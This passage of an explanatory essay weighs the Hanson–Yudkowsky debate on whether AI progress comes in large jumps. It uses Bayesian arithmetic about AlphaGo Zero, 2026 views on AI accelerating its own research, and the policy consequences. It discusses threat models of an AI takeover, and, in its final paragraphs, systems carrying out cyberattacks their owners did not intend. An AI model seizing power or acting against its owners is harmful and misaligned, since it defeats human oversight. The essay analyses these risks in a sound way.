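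Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple, general tool, like the methods that sort lists or fit a line to data. Such tools can far exceed human performance at particular tasks. But in his experience, software with a wide range of uses combines many tools in complicated ways, and the details of the combination matter more than any one tool. He therefore saw the discovery of another tool as little evidence about whether a single tool could ever be enough for such a wide range of uses.

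Bayes' rule shows how much one event should change an estimate. It multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if the alternative is true. Suppose 10% of notable AI advances are very large if AI is unusually lumpy, and 1% are if it is ordinary. Suppose also that someone initially sees a 20% chance that AI is unusually lumpy.

| Evidence | Chance that AI is unusually lumpy |
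|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One advance, which is very large | 71% |
| 20 advances, of which one is very large | 29% |
| 20 advances, of which two are very large | 82% |

Seeing one very large advance among 20 has a probability of about 0.27 if AI is lumpy and 0.17 if it is ordinary, so it raises the odds that AI is lumpy only 1.6-fold. Seeing two raises them 18-fold. Hanson was therefore right that a second large advance would be much stronger evidence, and that people should not judge AI by its most famous result without counting the ordinary advances too.

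The effect of one event also depends on the length of the record. If 100 of 10,000 recorded earthquakes were very large, one more changes the estimated rate from 1.00% to 1.01%. After a short record of 20 ordinary advances, the rule of succession used earlier gives an estimated rate of 4.5% for very large advances, which rises to 8.7% if the next advance is very large.

The example also assumes that a very large advance in Go is more likely if AI is unusually lumpy. Hanson would dispute this, because he expected large advances in narrow programs all along. If both hypotheses make such an advance equally likely, AlphaGo Zero is not evidence for either. The two men disagreed about what AlphaGo Zero was an example of, so agreeing on the arithmetic would not have settled their dispute.

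In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Kokotajlo suggested that GPT-2 and GPT-3 resembled AlphaGo Zero, in that a simple, existing design with a great deal of computation had beaten many specialised programs. These language models are more relevant to Hanson's claim than a Go program because they work on a wide range of tasks. But they are weaker evidence of a jump, since much of their improvement followed a known relationship between size and performance.

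In 2017, a reader proposed a fairer test. Evidence for Yudkowsky's view would include a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, or long-run data in which AI systems became more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that this was the most relevant kind of evidence. Language models have since met the second condition only partly. One basic design now handles many tasks that used to need separate programs, but developers add further training, tools and other software to it.

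Yudkowsky later wrote that events had favoured his side of the debate even more than he had argued, because systems needed so little complexity to generalise. He also acknowledged that if scale alone can produce impressive abilities, AI might remain for some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence, which favours a slower takeoff. Large-scale training is also expensive and hard to hide, and several companies now do it. The record since AlphaGo Zero therefore supports his claims about simple, general methods more than his claims about a single team pulling far ahead.

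### The dispute in 2026

By 2026, the argument had moved from single discoveries to whether AI was already speeding up its own development. The economics writer Noah Smith summarised both sides in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. Ramez Naam argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each further gain would require exponentially more money and computation, and that progress was not visibly speeding up. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accepted that progress had accelerated, but found that each unit cost more than the last. They concluded that new ideas in AI were probably getting harder to find.

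METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic, attributing perhaps 80% of the acceleration in the company's progress since late 2025 to AI. Smith cautioned that the estimate depends on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of ability. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared AI research with mathematics, where he thought models had taken about three years to go from unreliable addition to solving one of the field's most famous problems. He expected AI to find many easy improvements to its own design through sheer persistence.

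None of these arguments depends on one giant innovation. METR's estimate and Patel's forecast are about how quickly steps follow one another, so both could be correct even if every step were small. A company that benefits mostly from its own unreleased systems could then build a lead that Hanson's evidence about innovation sizes would not rule out. Naam, Garicano and Imas give better reasons to doubt such a lead than the patent data do, because rising costs would limit many small steps as well as a few large ones.

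Some experts still expect large discoveries to matter. *AI anxiety*, a newsletter article from early 2026, cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that human-level AI needs one or two more breakthroughs as important as AlphaGo. He did not predict that one company would keep those breakthroughs to itself. The article emphasises slow adoption, and notes that factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. Slow adoption limits how quickly an AI developer's customers change, but it limits the developer less if the developer uses the technology itself.

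In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defended the view that AI is a normal technology whose effects spread gradually. He said this holds unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. His position is an example of expecting gradual change without treating past base rates as a guarantee.

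Hanson has changed his mind less than many others. In *AI is Acceleration*, he wrote that recent events have taught people little about AI's long-term social effects. He regards most worries about AI as worries about the future in general, which AI may only bring sooner. It is surprising that he sees so little to learn from recent events, because he proposed several tests of his own view, and recent language models provide at least some of the evidence he once agreed was relevant.

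### What supporters conclude about regulation

Hanson has used his view of innovation to argue against large early efforts on AI safety. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said now was probably not the right time. In 2023 he compared such work to trying in 1500 to work out how to control twentieth-century organisations or weapons. He recommended saving resources for later, or improving how people control existing organisations. He also expected the change to an AI economy to take about a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to reveal systems that did not do what their owners wanted.

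His case for waiting depends on timing as well as lumpiness. He argued that efforts at control work best when people have experience with systems in use. Few people had that experience with general-purpose AI in 2019, but many companies had it by 2026. His reasoning therefore supports more work on controlling AI now than it did then, even for someone who still thinks a sudden takeover is very unlikely.

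Hanson would rather people insure against the transition than try to prevent it. In *AI is Acceleration*, he advises people to insure against suddenly losing their jobs, because wages could fall sharply once AI can replace almost all human labour. He also thinks inventors should normally pay for the resources they use and the harm they impose on others, such as the electricity, water and noise of data centres. These policies make sense whether progress comes in large or small steps.

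The economist who sided with Hanson at Econlib was even less worried than Hanson, and was surprised that he considered superintelligence plausible at all. One reason was that people learn more about the world from observation than from imagination. Basing policy on observation has a drawback, because people could not learn from a decisive takeover after it happened. They would have to learn from smaller events, such as a developer's lead growing over several years.

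Opposition to regulation does not have to depend on the size of innovations. *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, written by a supporter of continued AI progress, gives political reasons to doubt that governments would do much to delay it, including polarisation in Washington and competition with China. These predictions about governments would be equally relevant if AI progress were extremely lumpy.

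The argument could also support some kinds of regulation. If the main danger is that one company gains overwhelming power, governments could use competition law to stop it from buying its rivals or hoarding chips they need. But governments would have to weigh this against the risk that sharing dangerous methods more widely creates more opportunities for misuse. Hanson noted that keeping one system's values stable would not be enough in a world with many similarly capable systems. Preventing a general drift in their values would require strong global governance, which he thought would be hard to achieve soon.

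Even a low probability can justify a precaution if the stakes are high enough. Suppose a safety rule sacrifices 0.1% of the value a hostile takeover would destroy, and halves the chance of a takeover. The rule is worthwhile if the chance without it is above 0.2%. It isn't worthwhile at 0.02%, the result from counting years, but it is at 1.5%, the result from counting records. Hanson has objected to using tiny risks to justify large cuts in AI progress, while *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that people worried about AI commonly put the risk at 5% or more. Their disagreement over policy therefore depends largely on a number that the historical record can't determine to within a factor of 80.

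The estimate also leaves out harms that do not require a decisive lead. Several equally advanced companies could release systems that help people make weapons, or that carry out cyberattacks their owners did not intend. A government that thought a takeover by a single team was almost impossible would still have to decide how to test such systems and who should pay for the damage.
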